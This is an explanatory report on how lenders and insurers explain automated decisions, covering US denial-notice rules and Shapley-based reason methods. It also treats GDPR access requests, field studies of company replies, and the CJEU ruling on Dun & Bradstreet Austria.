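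The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own, so withdrawing them left the duty in place. The Act still requires specific reasons, and Regulation B and its commentary still require those reasons to be the factors the lender actually used. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July, but none of the three main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns the reasons lenders give for denials. The changes removed liability for policies with unintended discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special-purpose credit programmes.

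Federal Reserve examiners were still checking notices in July 2025, two months after the withdrawal. They told lenders that they often found denial reasons that were not specific enough, according to Today's General Counsel's *Federal Reserve Highlights Fair Credit Reporting Act Compliance Pitfalls* (2025). An examiner can spot a vague reason by reading the notice, but has to know how the lender reached its decision to find a false one.

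The CFPB may now be less likely to find false reasons that come from software. In spring 2026 it told Congress that its fair lending work was focusing on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports. Messages like those at Citi would be that kind of evidence. But a coding error that sends thousands of people the wrong reason involves no intent, so the agency would probably find it only by examining the notices separately from its search for discrimination.

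From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This would give applicants some of the information they now lack, but not necessarily the reasons they were refused. If a model reads a thousand variables, most of them may have made no difference to a particular refusal.

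Knowing the inputs could still be useful because some are themselves contentious. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) adds that when a lender refuses an applicant because of rental history, the applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

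### What lenders can object to

The CFPB's two circulars are policy statements, and most of what they require was already in the official commentary and notes, including the ban on simply ticking the closest reason on a form and the duty to disclose surprising factors. Lenders would therefore have a weak case for objecting that these duties should have gone through formal rule-making. The objection is stronger against the detailed examples. The example about shopping habits lists several details a lender might have to disclose, then adds "other relevant considerations", so a lender can't tell how much detail is enough.

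The CFPB's January report instructs lenders to "test and validate" their methods for deriving reasons, but it doesn't define an accurate reason for a model with a thousand variables. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025), written by lawyers for the industry, still described the report as the CFPB's clearest directives so far on issues that include deriving reasons from machine-learning models. Without a definition, two lenders could use the same model, choose different but defensible methods, and send the same applicant different principal reasons. Each could produce a validation report showing that its software had applied its method correctly.

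## How lenders compute the reasons for a denial, and how the methods disagree

Regulation B does not prescribe how a lender identifies its principal reasons for denying credit. The CFPB commentary describes two methods that suit a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and compares the total with a pass mark. In the first, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark. In the second, it compares the applicant's scores with the average for all applicants. A lender may also use any method whose results are substantially similar to either of these.

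### One applicant, two top reasons

Suppose a scorecard has a pass mark of 100 and an applicant scores 75.

| | Credit history | Card use | Job stability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20 | 30 | 25 | 75 |
| Average near the pass mark | 35 | 40 | 27 | 102 |
| Shortfall against that average | 15 | 10 | 2 | 27 |
| Average for all applicants | 38 | 55 | 32 | 125 |
| Shortfall against that average | 18 | 25 | 7 | 50 |

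The applicant did worst on credit history when compared with people near the pass mark, but worst on card use when compared with all applicants. Two lenders using this scorecard could therefore give different top reasons while both following the commentary.

If the applicant raises the credit-history score to the near-pass average of 35, the total is 90, which is still a denial. Raising the card-use score to the all-applicant average of 55 brings the total to 100, a pass, but only because that average happens to be high enough. If it had been 50, card use would still have been the top reason, but matching the average would have left the applicant at 95. Neither calculation uses the 25 points the applicant was missing, which was Barocas and colleagues' objection to this kind of comparison.

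If both lenders gave two reasons, they would name the same two factors, but whether job stability counts as a driver depends on the comparison. Moving credit history and card use to the near-pass averages brings the applicant to exactly 100 without a change in job stability, so job stability is not a driver. Moving credit history and job stability to the all-applicant averages also brings the applicant to 100, so job stability is a driver there because it belongs to a set of changes that would reverse the decision.

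An applicant whose notice gives only "credit history" would not learn how many points they needed or which average the lender had used.

These methods date from 1982. In *Innovation spotlight*, an archived blog post, the CFPB acknowledged that lenders might be uncertain how to apply them to AI models. In a note added later, the agency called the post incomplete but did not explain how to apply the methods.

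A lender can also analyze its scoring model perfectly and still give the wrong reasons, if another part of its process caused the denial. If an applicant passes the scorecard and an employee then refuses them, the commentary requires reasons from the employee's review. If a rule automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, the lender must disclose the bankruptcy.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

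A machine-learned model has no separate points for each factor, because the effect of one, such as heavy card use, may depend on late payments, the age of the credit file and hundreds of other inputs (features). Lenders can use Shapley values to divide the score among the features. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the bank Wells Fargo propose a version for denial notices.

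The lender first picks a reference, which is the profile of someone it would approve. It then creates hybrids that combine some of the applicant's values with some of the reference's. With n features, the contribution of feature k is:

> Eₖ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

S runs over every group of features that leaves out k, and |S| is the number of features in the group. v(S) is the score of the hybrid with the applicant's values for the features in S and the reference's values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature k switches from the reference's value to the applicant's. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S switch before k.

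With two features, the calculation needs only four scores. In this invented example, a higher score means more risk.

| Card use | Late payments | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Reference's | Reference's | 2 |
| Applicant's | Reference's | 5 |
| Reference's | Applicant's | 4 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 10 |

Card use adds 3 points if it switches first (5 − 2) and 6 if it switches second (10 − 4), for an average of 4.5. Late payments add 2 points if they switch first and 5 if they switch second, for an average of 3.5. The two averages sum to 8, the full gap between the applicant and the reference. Three of those points arise only when both problems are present, and the method splits them equally between the two.

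The calculation doesn't use the lender's cutoff, so the contributions are 4.5 and 3.5 whether the applicant has to fix one problem or both.

The number of hybrids doubles with every added feature. Nair and colleagues consider the exact calculation feasible for about 20 features, which requires around a million scores. A lender whose model uses a thousand features has to approximate the calculation or group features, and either step can change the result.

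### A large effect that drops off the notice

Dividing joint effects equally can hide an important factor. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines the Wells Fargo method, for which the bank later filed a patent application. The method measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high card use raise an applicant's log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

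The Shapley method assigns 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons leaves them off and lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting card use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If a credit bureau had misreported the applicant's card use, an applicant relying on the notice would not know to check it.

Suppose this applicant was 3.5 above the cutoff. Correcting card use alone would lead to approval, but correcting either late payments or inquiries alone would not. The notice is still correct, because correcting late payments and inquiries together would also reverse the decision, which makes both of them drivers. But it omits the two factors that could each have reversed the decision alone.

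Shanklin and colleagues point out that ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't solve the problem either. When two faults each trigger the same penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so this method gives neither fault any weight.

### Whom to compare the applicant with

The reasons depend as much on the reference profile the applicant is compared with as on the formula. According to Nair and colleagues, a common practice is to use a profile with the best or nearly the best value on every feature. They think medians or other percentiles would be more reasonable. A comparison with the nearest profile the lender would have approved would help the applicant most, because it shows the smallest changes needed. However, the boundary between approval and denial is itself an estimate, and a lender might struggle to explain to its customers why each had a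 different reference.

Their own example uses simulated data on 50,000 card customers, a cutoff at a 25% probability of default, and a reference point at the 75th percentile of each feature. The reference point has a default probability of 1.6%, and one refused applicant has 29.4%. On the log-odds scale, this applicant needed to move only about 7% of the way to the reference point to be approved. The calculation divides the whole distance among the features, with about 60% attributed to the age of the applicant's credit and 31% to inquiries in the past year. Credit age therefore ranks first, although fewer inquiries would probably have been enough for approval.

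Shanklin and colleagues argue that lenders should use a reference close to the pass mark for a denial notice, because the notice has to explain why the applicant did not qualify. This fits the commentary's near-pass method. But lenders that follow this advice can still disagree on the reasons.

In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) used simulated credit files to test how the choice of comparison group affects the reasons given for a denial. They trained a model made of many small decision trees, refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or because the model's trees sorted them much like the applicant. Switching from random to similar people changed the top reason for 32% of the refused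 applicants.

The effect was largest for an applicant who was using 53% of their card limit and had recently fallen seriously behind on a payment.

| | Random people who narrowly passed | Similar people who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of card limit used | 53% | 27% |
| Share with an overdue account | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card use | −0.07 | 1.14 |

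The applicant's file and the model were the same in both comparisons. The random group used its cards as heavily as the applicant did, so card use did not set the applicant apart. Everyone in the similar group had an overdue account, so late payments explained less of the difference. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case as an extreme example, and they counted only changes in the top reason when they calculated the 32%. They sorted the features into six groups, so two notices with four reasons each would share at least two reasons.

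### Features that overlap

Credit files often contain several measures of the same thing, which causes problems for Shapley values. One is that a hybrid file, which mixes the applicant's values with the reference's, can be impossible. Suppose the applicant owes $9,000 on a $10,000 limit and the reference owes $2,000 on the same limit. A hybrid might combine the reference's $2,000 balance with the applicant's 90% utilisation, which can't both be true on a $10,000 limit. The model's score for that file is a guess, but it still goes into the average. Nair and colleagues therefore recommend switching strongly correlated features together.

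Overlap can also crowd a notice. Another refused applicant in their illustration had three features for late payments, which accounted for 31%, 29% and 17% of the gap, while credit age accounted for 26%. These were the four largest contributions, so a notice with four reasons would spend three of them on late payments. When the researchers switched the three features together, late payments accounted for 76% and credit age for 30%. (The total exceeds 100% because other features counted in the applicant's favour.)

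In *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*, the online lender Upstart says it works in a different order, first calculating a value for each feature with SHAP, a widely used version of the Shapley method, and then adding up the values within each group. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this sum does not generally equal the value the group gets when its features switch together. In the Wells Fargo illustration, the difference was small for late payments, where the sum was 4.55 and the joint value was 4.48. But the value for credit age rose from 1.57 to 1.79 when the researchers grouped the other features, even though credit age itself stayed ungrouped.

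### From features to phrases

The way a lender groups features also affects the ranking. Suppose three features about credit inquiries each contribute 2 to a denial and one about late payments contributes 5. Late payments rank first when features are ranked separately, but inquiries rank first when they are grouped, with a total of 6. Grouping can also keep a harmful feature out of the notice. If one feature in a group contributes 3 and another contributes −3, the group's total is zero.

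The lender then has to describe the group in words. A large contribution from a group called "revolving credit" could mean either that the balance was too high or that the limit was too low. A factor can also count in an unexpected direction. In Sudjianto and Burakov's extreme case, the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the file counted against them in the comparison with random people. The researchers had built the simulation so that young files carried less risk when card use was high. A notice citing "length of credit history" would name a factor that did raise the score, but almost any reader would conclude that the history was too short.

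Upstart checks the direction in the phrase against the applicant's values, to avoid telling someone whose risk factor was low balances that their balances were too high.

It also changes the wording when data are missing. An applicant who did not report their savings gets the reason "lack of information regarding current savings and investments", which doesn't imply that the savings were too small. This is more accurate, but it may conflict with the CFPB commentary, which bars a lender from giving missing information as the reason when it has enough data to decide without it. Upstart could reply that its model scores the missing information, so the gap is a factor actually scored.

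### Testing the tools on real credit data

Lenders can buy software that identifies the features behind each refusal. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports an evaluation of several such tools by the non-profit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford.

The team used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 credit card applicants. It built two models it called simple, a logistic regression and a small neural network, and two complex models with 652 features each. It then selected 3,000 applicants whose predicted probability of default was above 10% in one of the complex models, and treated them as refused. Five companies used their own tools to name four features behind each refusal, and the team did the same with four open-source tools.

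Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers designed two tests of what they call fidelity. In one, they looked for other applicants with similar values on the four named features and checked whether the model would refuse them too. In the other, they changed the named features in the applicant's favour and checked whether the predicted risk fell more than when they changed randomly chosen or closely correlated features.

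The tools that did well on both tests, for simple and complex models alike, all used SHAP and selected the features that raised risk the most. Other tools ranked SHAP values by absolute size, or used LIME, which uses a simpler model to approximate the original near one applicant. These did well on simple models but poorly on complex ones. Some tools did no better than choosing features at random.

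Ranking contributions by absolute size can produce false reasons. If late payments contribute 2 to an applicant's risk and a long credit history contributes −5, the history ranks first, and the lender would cite the applicant's greatest strength as the main reason for the denial. According to Nair and colleagues, LIME has a different problem. It describes the model near the applicant, and that description may not hold as far away as an approved reference.

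Of the two fidelity tests, the one that changes features gives better evidence of which features drive the model's predictions. A tool could pass the similarity test by naming a feature that the model barely uses but that is correlated with one it uses heavily, because applicants who resemble each other on four features usually resemble each other on related features too. In the test that changes features, changing the features that even the better tools named lowered predicted risk only modestly. Blattner and colleagues attribute this to the complex models, which give each feature a small weight.

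The tools that did well on fidelity tended to agree with each other, though they often named somewhat different sets of features. They had little overlap with the tools that did badly. The good tools disagreed more on the complex models, but most of this disagreement disappeared when the researchers counted related features as one. For example, one tool might name mortgage payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, and both could lead to the same phrase on a notice. Some of the agreement is to be expected because all the good tools used versions of the same method, and they could also share its faults.

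A list of four features can describe a refusal fairly well and still be poor advice on how to get approved. In a further task, the companies proposed changes that might get each applicant approved within a year. For complex models, their proposals often failed to reverse the refusal unless they included many changes or impractically large ones.

The study did not test the reasons that consumers read. The data provider had masked the names of some features, so the team could not translate its results into the phrases on a denial notice. The team's models were also less refined than those lenders use.

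### False reasons and incomplete questions

Researchers have found that explanation methods disagree well beyond lending, and Krishna and colleagues named this "the disagreement problem". One response is to test which method most faithfully reflects the model's behaviour. But Shanklin and colleagues analyse eight such tests and prove that three can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

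One of those three, comprehensiveness, tests whether the model's support for its decision drops when the stated reason is removed. Another, sufficiency, tests whether the support remains when only the stated reason is kept. At the toy lender, which refuses only people with both problems, a notice that cites only income passes the first test and fails the second. At the stricter lender, the same notice fails the first and passes the second.

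Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation must match the model's behaviour, but the requirement doesn't specify what a stated reason means. Giving "income" as the reason could mean that the refusal depended on income or that income was enough to cause it. They think the purpose of a denial notice partly resolves this ambiguity, in favour of a reference near the pass mark, but they leave open how a lender should rank factors that act together. They also cite more pessimistic work by Azzolin and colleagues (2025) suggesting that, for one type of neural network, faithfulness may not be "a sensible design goal".

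The lending evidence mostly supports the view that the question is incomplete. Sudjianto and Burakov wrote the formula for default risk in their simulation, so they could compare explanations of the trained model with explanations of the true formula. With the same references, the top reason matched for 93% of refused applicants. Imperfections in the model therefore changed the top reason in about 7% of cases, while choosing different references changed it in 32%. In the FinRegLab study, most disagreement between good tools came from how finely they divided the features. In both studies, much of the disagreement came from using the tools to answer different questions, so several of the answers could be true.

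Some disagreements arise because a tool gives a false reason. A tool is wrong, for example, if it performs no better than chance or cites an applicant's greatest strength as a reason for the refusal. An auditor can separate such errors from legitimate differences by giving two tools the same references, the same groups of features and the same rule for joint effects. If the tools then agree, their earlier results differed because they were computing different things. If they still disagree, at least one of them is wrong or uses a poor approximation.

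An auditor who has only the notice can't check the stated reason, because the notice doesn't specify which average the lender used for comparison. "Credit history" is a defensible reason for the applicant with 75 points if the lender used the near-pass average, and a lender that used the all-applicant average could defend it as the second reason. A more specific notice might say, "Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, you lost the most points on credit history." Anyone with access to the scorecard and the averages could check whether that sentence is true.

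## What companies send back to GDPR access requests

Loan applicants in the United States get only what the lender puts in the notice, but people in the EU can also ask a company for information. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the company must tell them whether it holds personal data about them and, if so, send a copy. It must also disclose why it uses the data, where the data came from and who receives them. It has one month to reply, or up to three if it can show that the request takes a lot of work.

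The copy a company sends has to include more than what the person typed into a form. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, point out that the GDPR's examples include doctors' diagnoses, so the right of access also covers what others have inferred about a person. This matters for an audit because a decision may have been based on an inference, such as a high risk of missed payments.

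Article 15(1)(h) also requires a company that makes automated decisions to give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to describe the significance and likely consequences for the person. Custers and Heijne take "meaningful" to mean useful in practice, for example to someone deciding whether to correct their data or object to its use. Source code would not qualify, since few people could use it.

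### Which decisions the duty covers

Article 15(1)(h) refers to Article 22, which deals with decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies owe the explanation "at least in those cases". On a narrow reading, the duty applies only to such decisions, while on a broad reading it applies to automated decisions in general. An insurer that calculates a home insurance premium would have to explain the premium on the broad reading, but on the narrow one it could argue that the premium has no significant effect on the customer.

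The official translations of Article 15(1)(h) don't settle whether to read it broadly or narrowly, because they differ and all have equal legal force. Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, compared several and found that the Swedish text, which lacks a comma after the word for "profiling", favours the broad reading, while the Dutch text stays close to the English, which they consider narrower. The field studies of Article 15(1)(h) predate the CJEU's 2025 ruling on what an explanation must contain, so the companies in them had less guidance than companies have now.

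### Requests that get no answer

Dexe and colleagues recruited one customer at each of 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. Each customer asked how the insurer had set their home insurance premium. Two insurers never replied, and a third insurer took so long that the researchers considered it in breach of the GDPR. Tolsdorf, Fischer and Lo Iacono (2021), in *A case study on the implementation of the right of access*, cite larger studies of whether companies answer access requests in time. In one, 89% of 212 organisations did, and in another, 55% of 38 online tracking companies did.

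The privacy campaign group noyb reports much worse results in its *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026). It covers 121 access requests connected with the group's own cases since 2018, with at most two per company. Of these requests, 16.5% received a satisfactory reply, 53.7% received an incomplete one, and almost 30% received none.

These figures do not estimate how companies treat an average request. noyb brings cases against companies it suspects of breaking the law, and people who get a full answer have less reason to start a case. noyb argues that ordinary people would probably do worse, because its complainants had legal support and could send several reminders. That may be true, but nobody knows whether it outweighs the effect of choosing disputed cases. In its note on method, noyb explains how it selected the requests but not what it counted as a satisfactory reply.

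### Answers that leave out the logic

The customers in the insurance study sent a short letter that cited Article 15(1)(h) and invited the insurer to answer with formulas or in plain text. The letter did not mention the research, so that insurers would treat the senders like any other customer. The seven Swedish requests went out in the winter of 2018–19. The researchers first published those results in 2020, reporting that none of the answers was complete. The other 19 requests followed in 2020 and 2021.

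The two insurers mentioned earlier never replied, and three others replied without naming any factor that affected the price. Seventeen named factors but did not explain how they used them. Only four explained how at least one factor worked, including the insurer that had replied too late. A Danish insurer wrote that customers in areas with little burglary pay less than those in areas with a lot, but did not say how much less. Two Danish insurers disclosed the exact discounts they had applied.

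One Swedish insurer wrote that it used "all the data we have access to" and gave examples, including the customer's address, age and past claims. It declined to disclose its formulas and said it had no obligation to do so. A customer who wants to know why their premium rose learns very little from these examples.

Few insurers mentioned the indemnity limit, the most the insurer will pay out. Dexe and colleagues found this odd, since the limit would seem to matter a great deal to the price. The limit probably does affect the price, though the researchers had no pricing records to confirm this. The insurers may have thought the limit too obvious to mention.

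Custers and Heijne surveyed the data protection authorities of 30 European countries, received 21 completed forms, and interviewed experts from seven privacy organisations. The authorities reported what companies generally provide when a request concerns automated decisions, and said what information they considered essential.

| Type of information | Authorities reporting that companies provide it | Authorities calling it essential |
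|---|---|---|
| Data collected from the person | 12 of 12 | 14 of 16 |
| Data obtained elsewhere | 7 of 11 | 13 of 16 |
| Data inferred about the person | 8 of 12 | 13 of 16 |
| Categories or profiles assigned to the person | 7 of 12 | 14 of 16 |
| Description of how the algorithm works | 3 of 10 | 11 of 16 |
| The algorithm's code | 0 of 10 | 1 of 16 |

The description of the algorithm comes closest to a stated reason, and most authorities reported that companies do not provide it. The "3 of 10" figure counts regulators, so it does not show what share of replies described the algorithm. The regulators also had little experience to base their answers on. Among those that kept statistics on complaints about access, only two mentioned any that concerned automated decisions. Malta had one from before the GDPR, and Spain had one from a person who was refused a credit card. The Spanish regulator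 ordered the bank to give that person a complete answer.

Custers and Heijne write in their abstract that companies rarely or never provide most of the types of information they asked about. This fits the answers about consequences, where only one of eight authorities reported that companies listed the pros and cons for the person. But the claim is too strong for the personal data in the table, which most responding authorities believed companies did provide.

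### Exports with missing data

Tolsdorf and colleagues tested the other part of Article 15, the right to a copy of one's data. In late 2020 they opened accounts with ten online services, used them on several devices and kept a logbook of everything they did. They then collected their data from each service's privacy dashboard, where users can view and manage their data, and from the file the service offered for download. If anything was missing, they usually followed up with a formal request.

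For each service, they listed the categories of data that the copy should contain, based on the company's privacy statement and their own logbook. The table shows how many of these categories they found.

| Service | Expected categories | In the dashboard | In the standard export | In all sources together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | 21 | 8 | 11 | 21 |
| Netflix | 23 | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Amazon | 23 | 9 | 20 | 20 |
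| Google | 27 | 22 | 22 | 23 |
| Yahoo | 27 | 19 | 19 | 23 |
| Facebook | 37 | 22 | 30 | 30 |
| LinkedIn | 27 | 16 | 19 | 21 |
| Rakuten TV | 15 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| Zalando | 18 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Deezer | 19 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Only Spotify's export was complete, once a second file arrived 16 days after the request. The first file contained about half the categories. Most of the data the other services left out was technical, such as cookie identifiers and advertising IDs. Users don't knowingly supply this data and would have trouble noticing that it was missing.

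Complaining rarely helped. Netflix took 29 days to reply and then referred the researchers to the export they already had. Google sent another archive after the researchers pointed out the gaps, but it contained nothing new. Deezer offered a fuller export on a server that the researchers could not access, so its low score may reflect a technical fault rather than a decision to withhold data.

The scores also depend on the privacy statements. A company writes one statement for all its users, so the statement may list data that the company never collected from a particular test account. The export would then look incomplete even though nothing was missing. A company could also score 100% despite leaving a category out of its export, if its statement left out the same category and the logbook didn't reveal it.

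### Testing whether an answer is true

None of these studies established whether a company's account of its logic was true. Researchers can use a list of requirements to check what a reply covers, but to check its accuracy they would need to know how the system makes decisions, and these researchers did not have that information.

Several insurers denied that they made automated decisions. A Finnish one wrote that an employee makes the final decision on the price, and another that a price is an offer and not a decision. A Polish insurer described its software's role as "auxiliary". Dexe and colleagues could not check these claims, and they note that the insurers may have been trying to avoid the duty to explain or may have been telling the truth. They sent each insurer only one request, to avoid attracting attention, so they also could not tell whether customers with different policies would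 have received the same text.

The copy of the data is easier to check because people know much of what they did. Tolsdorf and colleagues could look for their recorded activities in the exports, and the auditors of TikTok compared the watch histories in their GDPR files with what their test accounts had watched. But an accurate copy does not explain a decision. A music service could list every song a person has played without revealing which ones led to a recommendation.

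A second disclosure can help an audit, as Twitter's downloadable ad files did in the audit of its notices. One Finnish insurer sent its customer a product description that also explained how it set premiums. An auditor could have compared the description with the letter and asked about any factor that appeared in only one.

If an insurer attributes part of a price to burglary in the area, an auditor could also test that answer by getting online quotes for the same flat at two addresses in areas with very different burglary rates, with everything else unchanged. Equal prices would cast doubt on the answer. Different prices would show that the address matters, but not that burglary is the reason, because one area might also flood more often. The test would not cover factors that insurers apply only to existing customers, such as how long they have held the policy.

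Internal records would allow a better check of companies' replies. Two Polish insurers said in their replies that the law requires them to give the insurance supervisor their tariffs and the grounds for them. The supervisor could therefore compare an insurer's reply with its tariff, which the customer can't see. Courts have also ordered disclosure in some gig work disputes.

### Why companies send short answers

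Ten of the 21 authorities told Custers and Heijne that companies cite trade secrets or intellectual property when people complain about access. Secrecy is a reasonable concern for an insurer or bank whose method of estimating risk is its main advantage over competitors. But under a recital of the GDPR, trade secrets should not lead a company to refuse all information. The French authority also expects companies to justify any refusal. An insurer could usually say which factors it uses, and whether each raises or lowers the price, without publishing its formula.

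Dexe and colleagues found that insurers that invoked confidentiality were not necessarily less open than the others. Some cited it to avoid the question, while others withheld only the formula and explained the rest. The researchers suggest that the more open insurers may have understood the question better.

Fraud is also a risk. Tolsdorf and colleagues cite studies in which researchers obtained other people's data because companies did not properly check who was asking. This justifies careful identity checks, but not a vague answer to someone who has passed them. A company might also fear that customers who know exactly how it sets prices will lie to pay less. That is a better reason to withhold the precise weight of each factor than to withhold the factors' names.

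There is little evidence on how much work access requests create for companies. noyb reports that over 70% of the company data protection officers it surveyed did not consider people's data rights a significant workload. That result may not apply to requests for the logic behind a decision, because a company can automate the export of a file but may need someone who understands the pricing model to explain one person's price accurately.

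### The Digital Omnibus

Companies also complain that people abuse the right of access, for example to gain an advantage in an unrelated dispute. The GDPR already lets companies refuse or charge for requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". In November 2025 the European Commission proposed going further in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to noyb, the proposal would limit access requests to "data protection purposes". *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, adds that companies could refuse, delay or charge for requests they claim are abusive.

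noyb and EDRi both oppose the change. The Commission maintains that the package as a whole preserves existing standards of protection, as the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) records. noyb presents its 121 requests as evidence that the real problem is companies breaking the law. The figures do show that many companies failed to answer properly, but noyb did not count abusive requests, so they cannot show that abuse is rare.

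Employees may have the most to lose from the proposed rules. In noyb's example, someone in a dispute over unpaid hours asks their employer for a record of their hours, and the employer rejects the request as abusive. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed rules to four cases that workers or regulators had won, including cases against Uber. The researchers concluded that workers would have found it harder to get the evidence they needed. The study was a thought experiment, the institute has a stake in the outcome, and courts might interpret the new rules more generously.

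The change could also affect audits, because a company might argue that a volunteer who sends a request for a research project is not pursuing a data protection purpose. The volunteer could answer that the right exists partly to let people check whether a company uses their data lawfully, which includes checking the company's explanation. It is hard to predict who would win, but even the threat of a dispute could discourage small research teams.

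The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification of data protection rules. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* had welcomed improvements in an earlier compromise text but still objected to provisions on how people exercise their data rights. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council then have to negotiate a common text, and the existing right of access applies until that text takes effect.

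## Dun and Bradstreet Austria, Uber and Glovo: answers examined by courts and regulators

The customers who asked insurers to explain their premiums could not check the answers because they had no access to the pricing rules. In three other disputes, courts or regulators examined what a company had told people about its automated decisions. Inspectors investigating the delivery platform Glovo watched employees open the company's systems. The cases against Dun & Bradstreet Austria and Uber depended mostly on what the companies had failed to explain or prove.

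### A good score and a refused contract

A mobile operator refused an Austrian woman, identified in the court papers as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because a credit agency had rated her credit as too weak in an automated assessment. When she asked the agency to explain, it said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

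An operator would hardly refuse such a small contract to someone with very good credit. The Vienna administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022) inferred from this contradiction, without having seen the calculation, that the agency's answers were very probably untrue. The agency may have sent the operator a different score from the one it disclosed to CK, or worked out the disclosed score later by a simpler method. But the agency's answer could also have been true if the operator, which alone knew how it had used the score, had misread it or set an unusually strict threshold.

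In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the answer did not enable CK to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. That judgment became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, and the city refused, saying the agency had already told her enough. She took the city to the Verwaltungsgericht (administrative court), which had to specify exactly what the agency had to disclose to her, because Austrian law allows enforcement only of a clearly defined act.

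The court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the agency should disclose: the data it had used, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. With these, CK could have recalculated her score. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This would have made the answer much harder to fake, because a company could invent a formula that yields one person's score but would struggle to find one that also fits a year of other people's scores.

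### What the Court requires of an explanation

The Verwaltungsgericht asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether an explanation must contain enough information for the person to verify it. It warned that without such a requirement, any company could give false information and the right of access would be useless.

The CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. It did not adopt the expert's list. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to help people contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is therefore not enough. But a company is not exempt from the duty to explain because its system is complicated.

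The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. An agency could write, for example, "If you had lived at your address for three years instead of one, your score would have been 60 instead of 45." CK could understand this kind of statement, called a counterfactual explanation, and a regulator with access to the software could test it by changing that one entry and rerunning the calculation. But many such statements can be true of one decision, and the judgment doesn't specify which ones the company must give, so an agency could report the effect of the address and leave out a larger effect of age.

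Much of the Vienna court's concern remains after the ruling. An explanation that most people can follow will often be too coarse to check, and most people cannot understand the formula that would let an expert check it. The obvious solution is for a company to provide both a readable summary and the formula. The ruling allows this, since the CJEU ruled out only a formula on its own, but does not require it.

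On the contradiction, the CJEU said that if the agency had never given CK the profile it sent to the operator, she could demand it as part of her personal data. If that profile differed from the result she had received, the agency had to explain the difference.

### Trade secrets

The agency had refused to disclose more because its algorithm was a trade secret. Austrian law supported the refusal, as it generally excluded access that would endanger such a secret. The CJEU held that this rule conflicts with the GDPR, which requires weighing the interests in each case.

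The company gives the material it claims is secret to the regulator or court, which weighs the person's interest in the information against the company's interest in secrecy. The regulator or court can then order full or partial disclosure. For example, it might let the person see the factors and the direction of their effect but not the formula.

This procedure could also expose false answers, because an authority that holds the formula can run it on the person's data. The Vienna court had asked about this use. The CJEU's answer covers only the weighing of interests, so the explanation will be checked only if the authority chooses to do so and has staff who can.

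### After the judgment

Twelve days later Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough and that an answer must deal with the individual's own case. It added that it could fine companies that failed to answer or cooperate.

In a 2023 ruling about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the CJEU held that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if a third party relies heavily on the score when it decides about the person. Someone who wants an explanation may therefore first have to show that the third party relied heavily on the score, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

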